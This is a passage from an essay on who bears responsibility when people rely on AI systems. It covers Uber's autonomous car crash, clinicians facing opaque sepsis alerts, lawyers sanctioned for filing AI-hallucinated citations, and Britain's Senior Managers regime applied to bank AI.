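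More control, better information and more time all increase the difference between *a* and *b*. Vasquez had full control of the brakes and could have seen Herzberg in time, but the alarm gave her only a fifth of a second to react. Uber had months to act, and it had video of its operators and records of every trip. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had restored the second operator, removed the one-second delay, and made the Volvo's braking work alongside its own system. It had also installed a camera that sounded a chime when an operator looked away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation, a later version of the software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The company evidently had considerable control over the risk, though it was easier to see which changes mattered after Herzberg's death.

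The principle does not excuse people who deliberately avoid information, as some of the Robodebt officials did. It would also be too lenient on a company that gave its overseers no time to check anything and then argued that nobody could have done better. In that case, the exposure should move to whoever designed the job.

### Clinicians and advice they cannot check

Doctors face a similar problem when they use AI. In Britain and the United States, courts generally decide whether a doctor was negligent by the standard of a competent professional. This is mostly conduct exposure, and it works reasonably well when the doctor can check the software's advice. If a program marks a shadow on an X-ray, a radiologist can look at the same X-ray and disagree.

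Other advice is much harder to check. Suppose a hospital's software uses hundreds of measurements to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next few hours. It flags 100 patients, of whom 10 are developing it. The doctor examines them, but they all still look well, and she cannot tell how the software reached its predictions. Treating everyone would give 90 people drugs they do not need, while treating no one would miss all 10 cases.

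Making her liable for each mistake would not help her tell the two groups apart. Like a bail judge before an election, she would lean towards the mistake that is safer for her. That mistake is probably treating everyone, because the record would be very damaging if a patient died after she had dismissed a correct warning.

It is fair to hold the doctor responsible for examining the patients and for knowing roughly how often the warnings are wrong. The hospital can do more, because it can test the software on its own past cases and choose how readily the software gives a warning. The developer knows best what data the software learned from. But an injured patient may find it harder to sue the developer, which can argue that its product only gave advice and that a doctor made the decision. The doctor's signature then shifts blame away from the developer, as Vasquez's presence in the driver's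 seat shifted it away from Uber.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

British law takes nearly the opposite approach. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to step in. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, for example if it speeds or hits someone.

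Responsibility for the driving passes to a company, the "authorised self-driving entity". Regulators can fine it, order it to fix problems, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. A company can commit a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds safety information from them. An earlier law, from 2018, makes the car's insurer compensate victims first, so they do not have to wait until these questions are settled.

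The Act follows the principle fairly closely, since it puts most of the legal risk on the organisation that can change the software. But the company's shareholders bear the cost of a fine, which may never affect the person who chose a dangerous braking rule. The user-in-charge's immunity also has limits. They must be fit to drive and must take over when the car signals them to. Once the time allowed for the handover runs out, they are liable again like any other driver. If that time is too short for someone who has been reading to look up and understand the road, the law will have created a new crumple zone, in which the user is blamed for a crash they had little chance of preventing.

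The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations. The government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 under a separate permit system. On that timetable, the immunity does not yet protect ordinary motorists in late 2026.

The immunity would not have protected Vasquez either, because it applies only to cars that the government has authorised as safe without a human monitor, and Uber's car was a prototype that depended on one. A safety driver testing such a car on a British road still has a driver's legal duties and could be prosecuted for watching a television show.

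## Lawyers who sign court filings written with AI

Lawyers keep signing court filings drafted with AI that cite decisions that do not exist, even though they seem to have the exposure, control and time needed to prevent this. A lawyer usually has days to check a filing, whereas Vasquez had seconds to correct Uber's car. The lawyer can also look up every case cited and refuse to file the document, and can lose money, reputation and the right to practise if it is wrong.

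Language models write by predicting which words are likely to come next, so they can produce a convincing case name, court and date for a decision no court ever made. This kind of error is known as a hallucination.

### What a signature promises

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every filing. Whoever presents the filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York judge P. Kevin Castel notes that a legal statement does not break the rule merely by being incorrect. This is conduct exposure, because the rule holds lawyers responsible for researching their claims rather than for winning.

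If an opponent asks for a penalty, the rule lets the lawyer avoid it by withdrawing the filing within 21 days. A judge who acts without such a request doesn't have to offer this grace period but, in New York's federal courts, must find that the lawyer acted in bad faith before penalizing the lawyer.

The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) lists the penalties available to English courts: public criticism, orders to pay the other side's costs, throwing out the case, referral to the lawyer's regulator, contempt proceedings and referral to the police. Carelessness can lead to a costs order, but contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true.

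### The lawyer who signed in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, but his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine", for decisions supporting the argument, and it produced decisions that did not exist.

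Schwartz was not allowed to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing in March 2023. LoDuca checked its style and grammar but read none of the cases it cited, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers said they could not find seven of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it.

Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca got more time by falsely saying he was on vacation, then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One began as a claim over a man's death and turned, without explanation, into a different passenger's complaint about being denied boarding. Schwartz had already searched for that decision and failed to find it, but he did not admit using ChatGPT until late May.

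Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith. He imposed a single $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and made them write to their client and to every judge named as an author of the fake decisions. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's brief. Much of the penalty was therefore for what they did after the first mistake.

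LoDuca was exposed to penalties for the filing but had control over it only on paper. Castel found that LoDuca signed the filing but "was not its author", and penalised him anyway because he had made no inquiry at all.

### The High Court's warning in Ayinde

In England, solicitors usually run a case and barristers draft the legal arguments. Frederick Ayinde was challenging a London council's failure to house him while it reviewed a decision on his homelessness application. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, signed a document citing five court cases that did not exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates.

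The council's solicitor pointed this out in February 2025. Ayinde's solicitors, a charity called the Haringey Law Centre, repeatedly asked Forey for copies but never got them. In March, the charity sent the council a reply that Forey had drafted. It called the mistakes "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain them. A judge ordered Forey and the charity to pay the council £2,000 each and referred the matter to their regulators.

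Forey denied using AI for her research, though she said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. The High Court did not find that she had used it. It saw two possibilities: she had deliberately cited fake cases, or she had used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would be contempt. The court decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and partly because the proceedings could not address possible failures by the people who trained and supervised her. Her chambers disputed that her supervision was inadequate. The court referred her to her regulator again and warned that its leniency was not a precedent.

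The judgment also covers a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank. The client had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One of the fake decisions bore the name of the judge who was reading the papers, which helped persuade the High Court that the solicitor had not meant to deceive anyone.

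### Two immigration lawyers suspended in 2026

In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, punished two lawyers more severely in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). Their briefs in an immigration case cited nonexistent decisions and grossly misrepresented real ones. According to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*, the lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, blamed typing mistakes and repeatedly denied that AI was responsible. They eventually admitted that their brief writers had probably used AI without permission and that they themselves had not checked the citations. Varona (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* that the writers had no licence to practise law.

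The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. This suspension led the Board of Immigration Appeals to also suspend Sethi from appearing before it, the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security for the same six months, as Mullane (2026) explains in *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI*. Sethi objected that his clients would suffer, but the board found this claim too vague and speculative.

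### Supervisors, firms and clients

In all these cases, the signer had relied on someone else's research, blamed someone else's work, or worked with little checking by others. In response, courts have held supervisors responsible too. Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. The High Court said it would ask in future cases whether heads of chambers and managing partners had taken practical steps to prevent misuse of AI.

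It also protected someone who might have become a moral crumple zone. A paralegal at the Haringey Law Centre had sent the email about "cosmetic errors", and she appeared from the documents to have written it. Internal messages showed that she had passed every question to the barrister or her supervisor and followed their instructions. The court found her entirely blameless and referred the supervisor to his regulator.

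American judges have not always penalised the firm. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* describes how a firm avoided a penalty after one of its lawyers accepted responsibility and the firm promised more training. In Delaware, three lawyers broke professional rules, but the judge fined only two of them $3,000. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility for it. Sparing him is fair if he had no time to check it, but a firm could exploit such leniency by always sending filings to its local counsel late.

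Training lawyers to check AI output does not guarantee that they will. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for AI hallucinations in an emergency motion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). The firm had told lawyers in a compulsory course to "trust nothing and verify everything", as The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) reports.

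When a lawyer files false citations, the client sometimes loses the most. In a New York trademark case, a lawyer did so three times, and the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes*. In what appears to be the same case, the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the errors, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. An order like that gives a lawyer skin in the game, whereas Mata's lawyers paid their $5,000 to the court.

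### The range of penalties and the rising count

Penalties vary widely. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an Ontario lawyer had to pay the provincial regulator C$31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such figure in Canada. The law firm Steptoe describes a Mississippi case in which both sides cited invented decisions. The judge removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from the district's federal court for two years. An international court has also banned a lawyer, according to So's *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (2026).

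A large fine may cost a lawyer little in practice. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a Cleveland lawyer whom a federal court fined $7,500. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. She owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, so another fine could hardly deter her. In November, Ohio's supreme court suspended her indefinitely for this and other misconduct.

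Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and data analysis in Paris, keeps the best-known database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It includes cases in which people represented themselves and so had no law licence to lose. It held 129 cases in May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*), 1,459 a year later (Fortune, 2026) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

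The rise does not show that penalties have failed, because the count also depends on how much lawyers use AI and how often courts catch false citations. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and leave 40% unchecked. If 2% of the unchecked documents contain a false citation and courts catch a quarter of those, the count is 200. Two years later, lawyers file 400,000 such documents and leave 20% unchecked. If the 2% rate stays the same but courts now catch half of the false citations, the count is 800, although the share of unchecked filings has halved. Nobody knows the real figures, because the database does not record properly checked filings. But use of AI has certainly grown, and detection has improved. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how legal databases now flag some fake citations.

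New cases have recently declined. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions from recent months. The decline is also weak evidence that penalties work, since Charlotin mostly credits better AI models for it. In the invented example, models that made a quarter as many mistakes would bring the count back to 200 without anyone checking more. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law.

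### When checking pays

Some lawyers have cited fake cases again after a warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised it would not happen again and then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. Most lawyers are presumably less reckless, but even a sensible one may have little financial reason to check.

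Suppose a lawyer who bills $300 an hour needs three hours to check a filing, which means giving up $900. If the filing has a 2% chance of containing a false citation, and someone has a 50% chance of detecting it, a lawyer who doesn't check has a 1% chance of getting caught. A $5,000 fine adds an expected cost of only $50, but a $100,000 loss of reputation adds $1,000, which makes checking worthwhile.

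| What the lawyer faces | Cost of checking | Expected loss from not checking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of $5,000 | $900 | $50 |
| Fine and $100,000 loss of reputation | $900 | $1,050 |
| The same losses, but the lawyer thinks the chance of a false citation is 0.1% | $900 | $52.50 |
| Fine only, but software makes checking cheap | $30 | $50 |

The second row helps explain why courts can impose small fines. Castel took the publicity into account when he decided that $5,000 was enough. But reputation may become a weaker deterrent as these errors become more common. Fortune put the rate at about five new cases a day, and few of those lawyers will make the news as Schwartz did.

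The third row describes Schwartz, who testified that he never thought ChatGPT could make up a case. As in the laboratory experiments on checking, a penalty does little to make people check a machine they are sure is right. A lawyer who has read about Schwartz has less excuse for being so sure.

Cheap software can make even a small fine effective, as in the last row, but only against the errors the software finds. It can confirm that a cited decision exists far more easily than it can confirm that the decision supports the argument. To check the second point, the lawyer still has to spend most of the three hours reading, and an opponent is less likely to notice a subtle misreading than an invented case.

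### Judges who withdrew their own orders

In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders containing similar errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a shareholders' lawsuit after a lawyer pointed out false quotations and misdescribed cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in education. The original order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

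Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges for an explanation and published their replies that October. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, against the office's policy, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used another AI tool, Perplexity. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

Like LoDuca, the judges had signed work they had not properly checked, but they had much less to lose. Rule 11 does not apply to judges, who are also immune from lawsuits over their rulings. They faced public embarrassment and a senator's questions. An order can do more harm than a lawyer's brief because it binds people as soon as a judge issues it.

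Judges' immunity makes their written reasons more important, because an appeal court and the public use those reasons to assess whether a ruling was sound. If an order contains invented quotations, the judge has not given a true account of why one side won. Under English guidance, which the High Court summarises, judges should check anything an AI tool provides before relying on it.

### Checked citations and borrowed arguments

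Suppose a lawyer gives an AI model the other side's motion and asks it to write a response. She reads every case the response cites, confirms that each supports the point it is cited for, and files the response unchanged. She has met most of her duty to check, but it is less clear that she is the argument's author.

A lawyer who signs a filing does not need to have thought of its argument herself. Lawyers have long borrowed arguments from textbooks, colleagues and old briefs, and Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. If authorship is a matter of judgment, as Walton holds, she does need to have decided that the argument was right for her client.

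By that standard, Schwartz authored more of his filing than she did of hers in one respect, because he chose the argument himself and she left that choice to the model. His first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing.

A lawyer who carefully checks a filing written with AI comes closer to being its author. A law firm's summary of the Ninth Circuit's ruling, *A.I. FLAMEOUT Lawyers Clipped for Hallucination Intoxication*, explains that confirming a case exists is not enough and that a lawyer must "read and reason". To tell whether a decision supports a step in the argument, she has to follow that step, and by the end she may understand the argument as well as if she had written it.

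A lawyer who checks every citation can still miss what the model left out. It may have omitted a leading case against her client, which English solicitors must bring to the court's attention if they know of it, or a simpler argument that would win without conceding anything. A judge could test whether the argument was hers by asking why she had not argued the case another way. If she had considered the alternatives and rejected them, the argument would be hers even if the model had written every word. If she could reply only that the citations were correct, she would still be responsible for the argument, even though she had not chosen it.

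## Named senior managers in British finance

Senior managers in British banks answer for whole areas of business, whereas a lawyer vouches for one document at a time. Since 2016, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required these managers and their employers to put in writing, before anything goes wrong, which areas each manager is responsible for. The regime contains no special rules for AI, but it covers any use of AI in a manager's area.

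### Why Parliament wanted names

After the 2008 crisis, regulators struggled to hold individuals responsible for the failure of large banks. At HBOS, which survived only through a rescue, they fined and banned one executive, Peter Cummings, who had run its corporate lending. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. If a committee had backed a disastrous line of lending, each member could truthfully say that the decision was not theirs alone. When the regulator approved senior bankers for their posts, it did not record what each was in charge of.

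Parliament passed a law that year to make firms settle the question in advance. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforce it. The PRA supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA supervises how financial firms treat their customers. The regime has applied to banks since 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other financial firms since 2019.

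### What a named manager owes

The regulators keep a list of senior posts, such as chief executive, chief risk officer and head of operations. A firm must write a statement of responsibilities for each person who holds one. It must also assign certain duties to a named manager, including, as the Bank of England explains, the firm's compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules. Under the "certification" part of the regime, the firm itself must carry out yearly checks on less senior staff who could do serious harm.

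A regulator can penalise a senior manager in two main ways. Under the "duty of responsibility", it must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the breach happened in the manager's area, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or end it. Under the conduct rules, it must prove that the manager personally fell short, for example by not taking reasonable steps to keep the business under effective control. In both cases the regulator has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true, and the manager can take the case to a tribunal.

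The penalties are public criticism, an unlimited fine, suspension and a ban from the industry. A separate criminal offence carries up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail.

Senior managers have conduct exposure, because those who took reasonable steps face no penalty. A senior manager accepts the risk beforehand and can decline it, as with Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check", but answers only for carelessness. Luck still affects who is penalised, because regulators rarely investigate until something has gone wrong.

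### The presumption that Parliament dropped

The 2013 law originally put the burden of proof on the manager. If a firm broke a rule, the responsible manager would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps. The government abandoned this in 2015, before it took effect, and Parliament replaced it with the present duty in 2016.

The government dropped the presumption mainly because it had decided to extend the regime from banks to tens of thousands of other firms, many of them small, and considered the presumption disproportionate for them. Bankers and their lawyers had also objected that it treated people as guilty until they proved their innocence, which might breach their human rights and discourage good candidates from taking the posts. Critics of the change attributed it to successful lobbying by the banks.

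The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose 100 firms break a rule, and 80 of the responsible managers were careful and 20 careless. The surviving records show whether a manager was careful for half of each group, and nobody can tell for the rest.

| Who must prove the case | Careless managers penalised | Careful managers penalised |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | 20 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
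| The regulator | 10 of 20 | 0 of 80 |

The presumption catches every careless manager but also punishes twice as many careful ones. Its defenders could reply that these numbers would change, because managers who had to prove their care would keep better records. The present rule is fairer to individuals, but it gives careless managers less reason to keep clear records.

### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

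In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new computer platform. Financial Reporter's *PRA fines former TSB CIO under SMCR rules over IT failures* reports that the data arrived intact but the platform began to fail immediately. The failure affected 5.2 million customers, and some waited more than six months for normal service, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, and the two regulators fined it £48.65 million in December 2022.

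The platform's supplier, SABIS, belonged to the Spanish bank Sabadell, which also owned TSB. Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer and the named manager for its compliance with the outsourcing rules. According to the PRA, he had been an executive at Sabadell and had run SABIS's Spanish parent company before joining TSB in 2015. In April 2023, the PRA fined him £81,620. The fine would have been £116,600, but he received a 30% discount for settling.

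City AM's *TSB Bank’s ex-chief information officer fined more than £80,000 over IT debacle* reports that the PRA found he had not ensured that TSB itself obtained enough assurance from SABIS before going ahead with the migration. The PRA did not accuse him of causing the technical faults. SABIS depended on suppliers of its own, and TSB's policy required SABIS to manage them properly. Eight weeks before the migration, according to the PRA's notice as quoted by The Stack, SABIS's arrangements for managing them were still incomplete and did not meet the policy. SABIS admitted the gap and had trouble closing it. TSB and SABIS took some steps but did not fully resolve the problem before the migration.

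Abarca was therefore expected to have checked whether SABIS could run the platform, whether it controlled its suppliers, and whether TSB had its own evidence of both. O'Connor gives the period of his breach as 7 March 2016 to 22 April 2018. That runs from the regime's first day to the migration, so the PRA penalised him for two years of supervision, not for the months of disruption that followed. If the platform had worked, he would probably not have been penalised for the same supervision.

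Abarca had the authority, information and time that Vasquez lacked in Uber's car, so he does not look like a moral crumple zone. His history may have made him less suspicious of the supplier. A manager who once ran the supplier's parent company knows its strengths but may find it hard to imagine the supplier failing, as LoDuca did with a colleague of 25 years. The supplier also belonged to TSB's own owner, so any executive would find it awkward to hold it to account.

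### Buying a model from a supplier

The case applies to AI fairly directly, since most banks buy at least some of their models or build on someone else's. Suppose the manager at the plumber's bank buys a system for assessing loan applications that the vendor built on a larger company's language model. The vendor reports that the system was right about 97% of past applicants. By the standard applied to Abarca, the manager should not rely on that figure alone.

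An overall accuracy figure can hide a serious weakness. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, a system that is wrong about 21% of them and 1% of everyone else is still right 97% of the time. Testing it on the bank's own past applications, with self-employed people counted separately, would reveal this even if nobody at the bank understood how the model works. The manager should also find out who supplies the underlying model, what happens when that company changes it, and whether the bank could go back to human loan officers if the new version did worse. The bank would have to repeat its tests after each change, just as TSB had to keep supervising SABIS after signing the contract.

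The regime is weaker for AI than for ordinary computing because an AI system's mistakes can go unnoticed. TSB's customers could not reach their accounts, so they, the press and the regulators knew of the failure within hours. A self-employed applicant whom the system wrongly refuses will probably blame the bank's caution or their own finances. A manager could therefore supervise the system's vendor as loosely as Abarca supervised SABIS and never come to a regulator's attention.

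### Reasonable steps for AI

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* that regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance the FCA expects from senior managers. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque systems, particularly the risks to consumers.

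In their April replies, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the committee's charge that they were waiting to see what happened, as Wiles (2026) reports in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the FCA pointed to a 2024 document explaining how existing rules, including the regime, apply to AI. But most managers already knew the rules applied to them and were unsure what would satisfy those rules.

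It is not obvious which manager must take the steps. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to focus on the head of operations, who usually runs a firm's technology, and on the chief risk officer. But the manager in charge of lending is responsible for how the bank treats borrowers, and Addleshaw Goddard doubts that this manager could avoid responsibility by blaming colleagues in IT. One faulty credit model could therefore fall under the duties of three managers. This is again the problem of many hands, although each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities.

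The law firm Addleshaw Goddard tests the standard with a hypothetical case. A manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, knowing that it will sometimes behave unexpectedly and that the safeguards are imperfect. The tool cuts customers' wait for a decision from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the decision is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally to blame, but accepts that this is arguable under the current rules.

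The answer probably depends on what the manager did after approving the tool, since the duty covers stopping breaches from continuing as well as preventing them. If the tool handles 100,000 customers a year and fails 5% of them, it harms about 400 people in the first month. A manager could reasonably approve the tool on good evidence and not foresee exactly whom it would harm. Leaving it running for a year without checking its results would be much harder to defend, because it would have harmed 5,000 people by then, and the manager could have checked its decisions even without being able to inspect the model.

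### The Mills Review

In July 2026, the FCA published a review of AI in consumer finance led by one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, describe the review's scale of five roles for a person working with AI. An Operator asks the AI for help, a Collaborator plans and acts alongside it, and a Consultant gives guidance while the AI leads. An Approver, such as the bank's clerk with two hundred refusals to confirm, signs off on key steps that the AI has prepared. An Observer monitors an AI that acts within limits set in advance.

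The review found that the regime works well for the first three roles. For the last two, it warned that opaque models, and models whose performance drifts, could make it harder to identify the manager who was really responsible, or for managers to show they had taken reasonable steps. It recommended clearer guidance and better testing tools, but no new senior post for AI. No respondents wanted to change the basic model of accountability.

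The burden of proof adds to this difficulty. In the example of 100 firms, suppose opaque systems raised the share of unclear cases from half to four-fifths. Regulators could then prove fault against only four of the 20 careless managers. A manager may therefore be safer from penalties with a system whose decisions nobody can reconstruct, unless regulators treat a missing record as carelessness in itself.

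Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) quotes the review as saying that a useful answer "is not enough if the basis for it cannot be reconstructed". It also questions whether a human in the loop is a safeguard if that person lacks the information to challenge the AI. Kirk and colleagues advise firms to document what the overseer must do and when they can intervene. A manager who followed this advice would have to decide how many refusals a clerk can properly review in a day, and two hundred would be hard to justify.

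### The FCA's examples and its statement on agents

The FCA published *AI in financial services*, a collection of examples of good and poor practice, on 19 October 2026. The examples come from its supervision of firms and from trials in which it helps firms test AI. They cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and resilience to failures, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, which is close to Abarca's mistake (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026).

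Lawyers disagree about how much this helps. A LawFuel article from the law firm Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and to be ready with evidence. A month after the examples appeared, David Rundle, a partner at another law firm, BCLP, complained in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026) that they reveal little about what the regulator expects.

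On 24 November, the FCA followed with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for AI agents, systems that take actions such as moving money instead of only advising. It addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, but the regime requires named managers only at firms that the regulators authorise. If an agent built by an unregulated technology company mishandles a customer's savings, the regulators can question a named manager at the bank but may have no such manager to question at the technology company.

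Together, the Abarca case, the Mills Review and the lawyers' advice make it fairly clear that taking "reasonable steps" with AI means knowing where the business uses it, testing it before launch, monitoring it afterwards, obtaining evidence from suppliers and keeping records. How good the results have to be is still vague. A manager cannot look up what rate of wrongful refusals is tolerable, or how opaque a model may be before using it becomes unreasonable. Past penalties are a limited guide because, as Addleshaw Goddard notes, most of them predate modern AI.

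Some vagueness in a standard is useful. If the FCA declared a 2% error rate acceptable, firms would aim for 2% even where they could easily do better, and the figure would be wrong for some products. But a person who risks their career on a standard can fairly ask for more than a promise that somebody will apply it sensibly later.

### Whether the regime changes conduct

The PRA has a high opinion of the regime. In its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), it says the regime is "widely regarded" as having made financial firms safer. In a survey for the PRA's own 2020 evaluation, about 95% of firms said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour.

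This is weak evidence because the PRA was assessing its own policy and the firms were answering their own supervisor. People may also believe they have become more careful when they have not. A 2019 FCA review of banks was less favourable and found that firms often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

A better test would compare similar firms with and without the regime, as Koudijs and colleagues compared bankers who had married before and after a change in the law. Banks could be compared with insurers, which joined more than two years later, but the two differ in many ways, and banks were adapting to other new rules at the same time.

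Few cases have been brought against individuals, and O'Connor calls Abarca's fine a relatively rare example. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* says the firm knew of no earlier fine under the regime for an individual's conduct, but in 2018 the regulators had fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Staley was fined for his own actions, while Abarca was fined for failing to supervise, which is the kind of fault the regime was mainly designed to address.

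A small number of cases could mean that the regime deters carelessness or that regulators seldom catch it. Either way, few managers can conclude from it that a fine is likely. If the regime changes behaviour, it probably does so more through the written statement and the fear of a public investigation than through fines. The statement makes it harder for a manager to assume that someone else is checking, and an investigation can damage a career even if it ends without a penalty.

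### Who may pay the fine

A fine would do little to deter a manager if the employer paid it. The FCA forbids firms to pay fines it has imposed on their present or former employees, or to take out or claim on insurance that would cover those fines. The PRA has similar rules. Insurance may still cover the cost of defending a case, which can exceed the fine. This seems right, because innocent managers need a defence too, and the manager still bears the fine, which is the loss that matters for deterrence.

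Firms can compensate managers in advance by paying them more, as some banks apparently did when regulators made bankers wait longer for their bonuses. The extra pay doesn't remove a manager's incentive to avoid a fine. If a firm raises her salary by £20,000 because she could face a £100,000 fine, she still loses the £100,000 if a regulator fines her, whereas she would lose nothing if the firm could promise to reimburse her.

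The fines on managers are small compared with the harm. Abarca's was about 0.1% of the total TSB paid in fines and redress. But few people could pay much larger fines, and someone who expected one mistake to ruin them might refuse the job or avoid every unfamiliar technology.

### Paperwork and caution

Some managers may already be too cautious. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Treasury Committee apparently heard evidence that unclear standards and fear of personal liability were holding back AI in some areas. Excess caution can harm customers too. Suppose a bank's 40 loan officers wrongly refuse 800 of 10,000 applicants a year, or 20 each, and an AI system would wrongly refuse 500. Adopting the system would mean 300 fewer wrongful refusals a year. But a manager who thinks only of personal risk will keep the loan officers, because nobody has added up their 800 errors, while all 500 of the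 system's errors would trace back to the manager's approval.

To correct this, a regulator would have to ask the manager to justify the existing process by the same standard as the new one. If the bank had to estimate its loan officers' wrongful refusals too, someone would have to defend the decision to keep using loan officers.

The complaint about paperwork has a similar source. A manager accused of carelessness needs records of meetings, warnings and approvals, and producing them is easier than supervising well. A manager who has two hundred pages of minutes but never properly tested the model may be easier to defend than one who tested it thoroughly and wrote nothing down. The reasoning scores in the forecasting tournament had the same weakness. Regulators could reduce the problem by asking for test results and for an example of a change the manager made because of them, which is harder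 to fake than a list of meetings.

The government thinks the regime's burden has grown too heavy and wants to halve it. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, published in April 2026, confirmed plans to remove the certification rules from statute, so that regulators can replace them with lighter ones, and to reduce the number of posts that need a regulator's advance approval. The FCA and PRA announced a first set of smaller changes the same month. The rest depends on legislation, whose timing was still unclear in April, according to *Phase 1 SMCR Changes* (2026).

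A bill before Parliament would let firms fill some senior posts just by notifying the regulator. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) explains that the firm would still have to assess whether the person was suitable, and that the new manager would have all the usual duties. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could be appointed.

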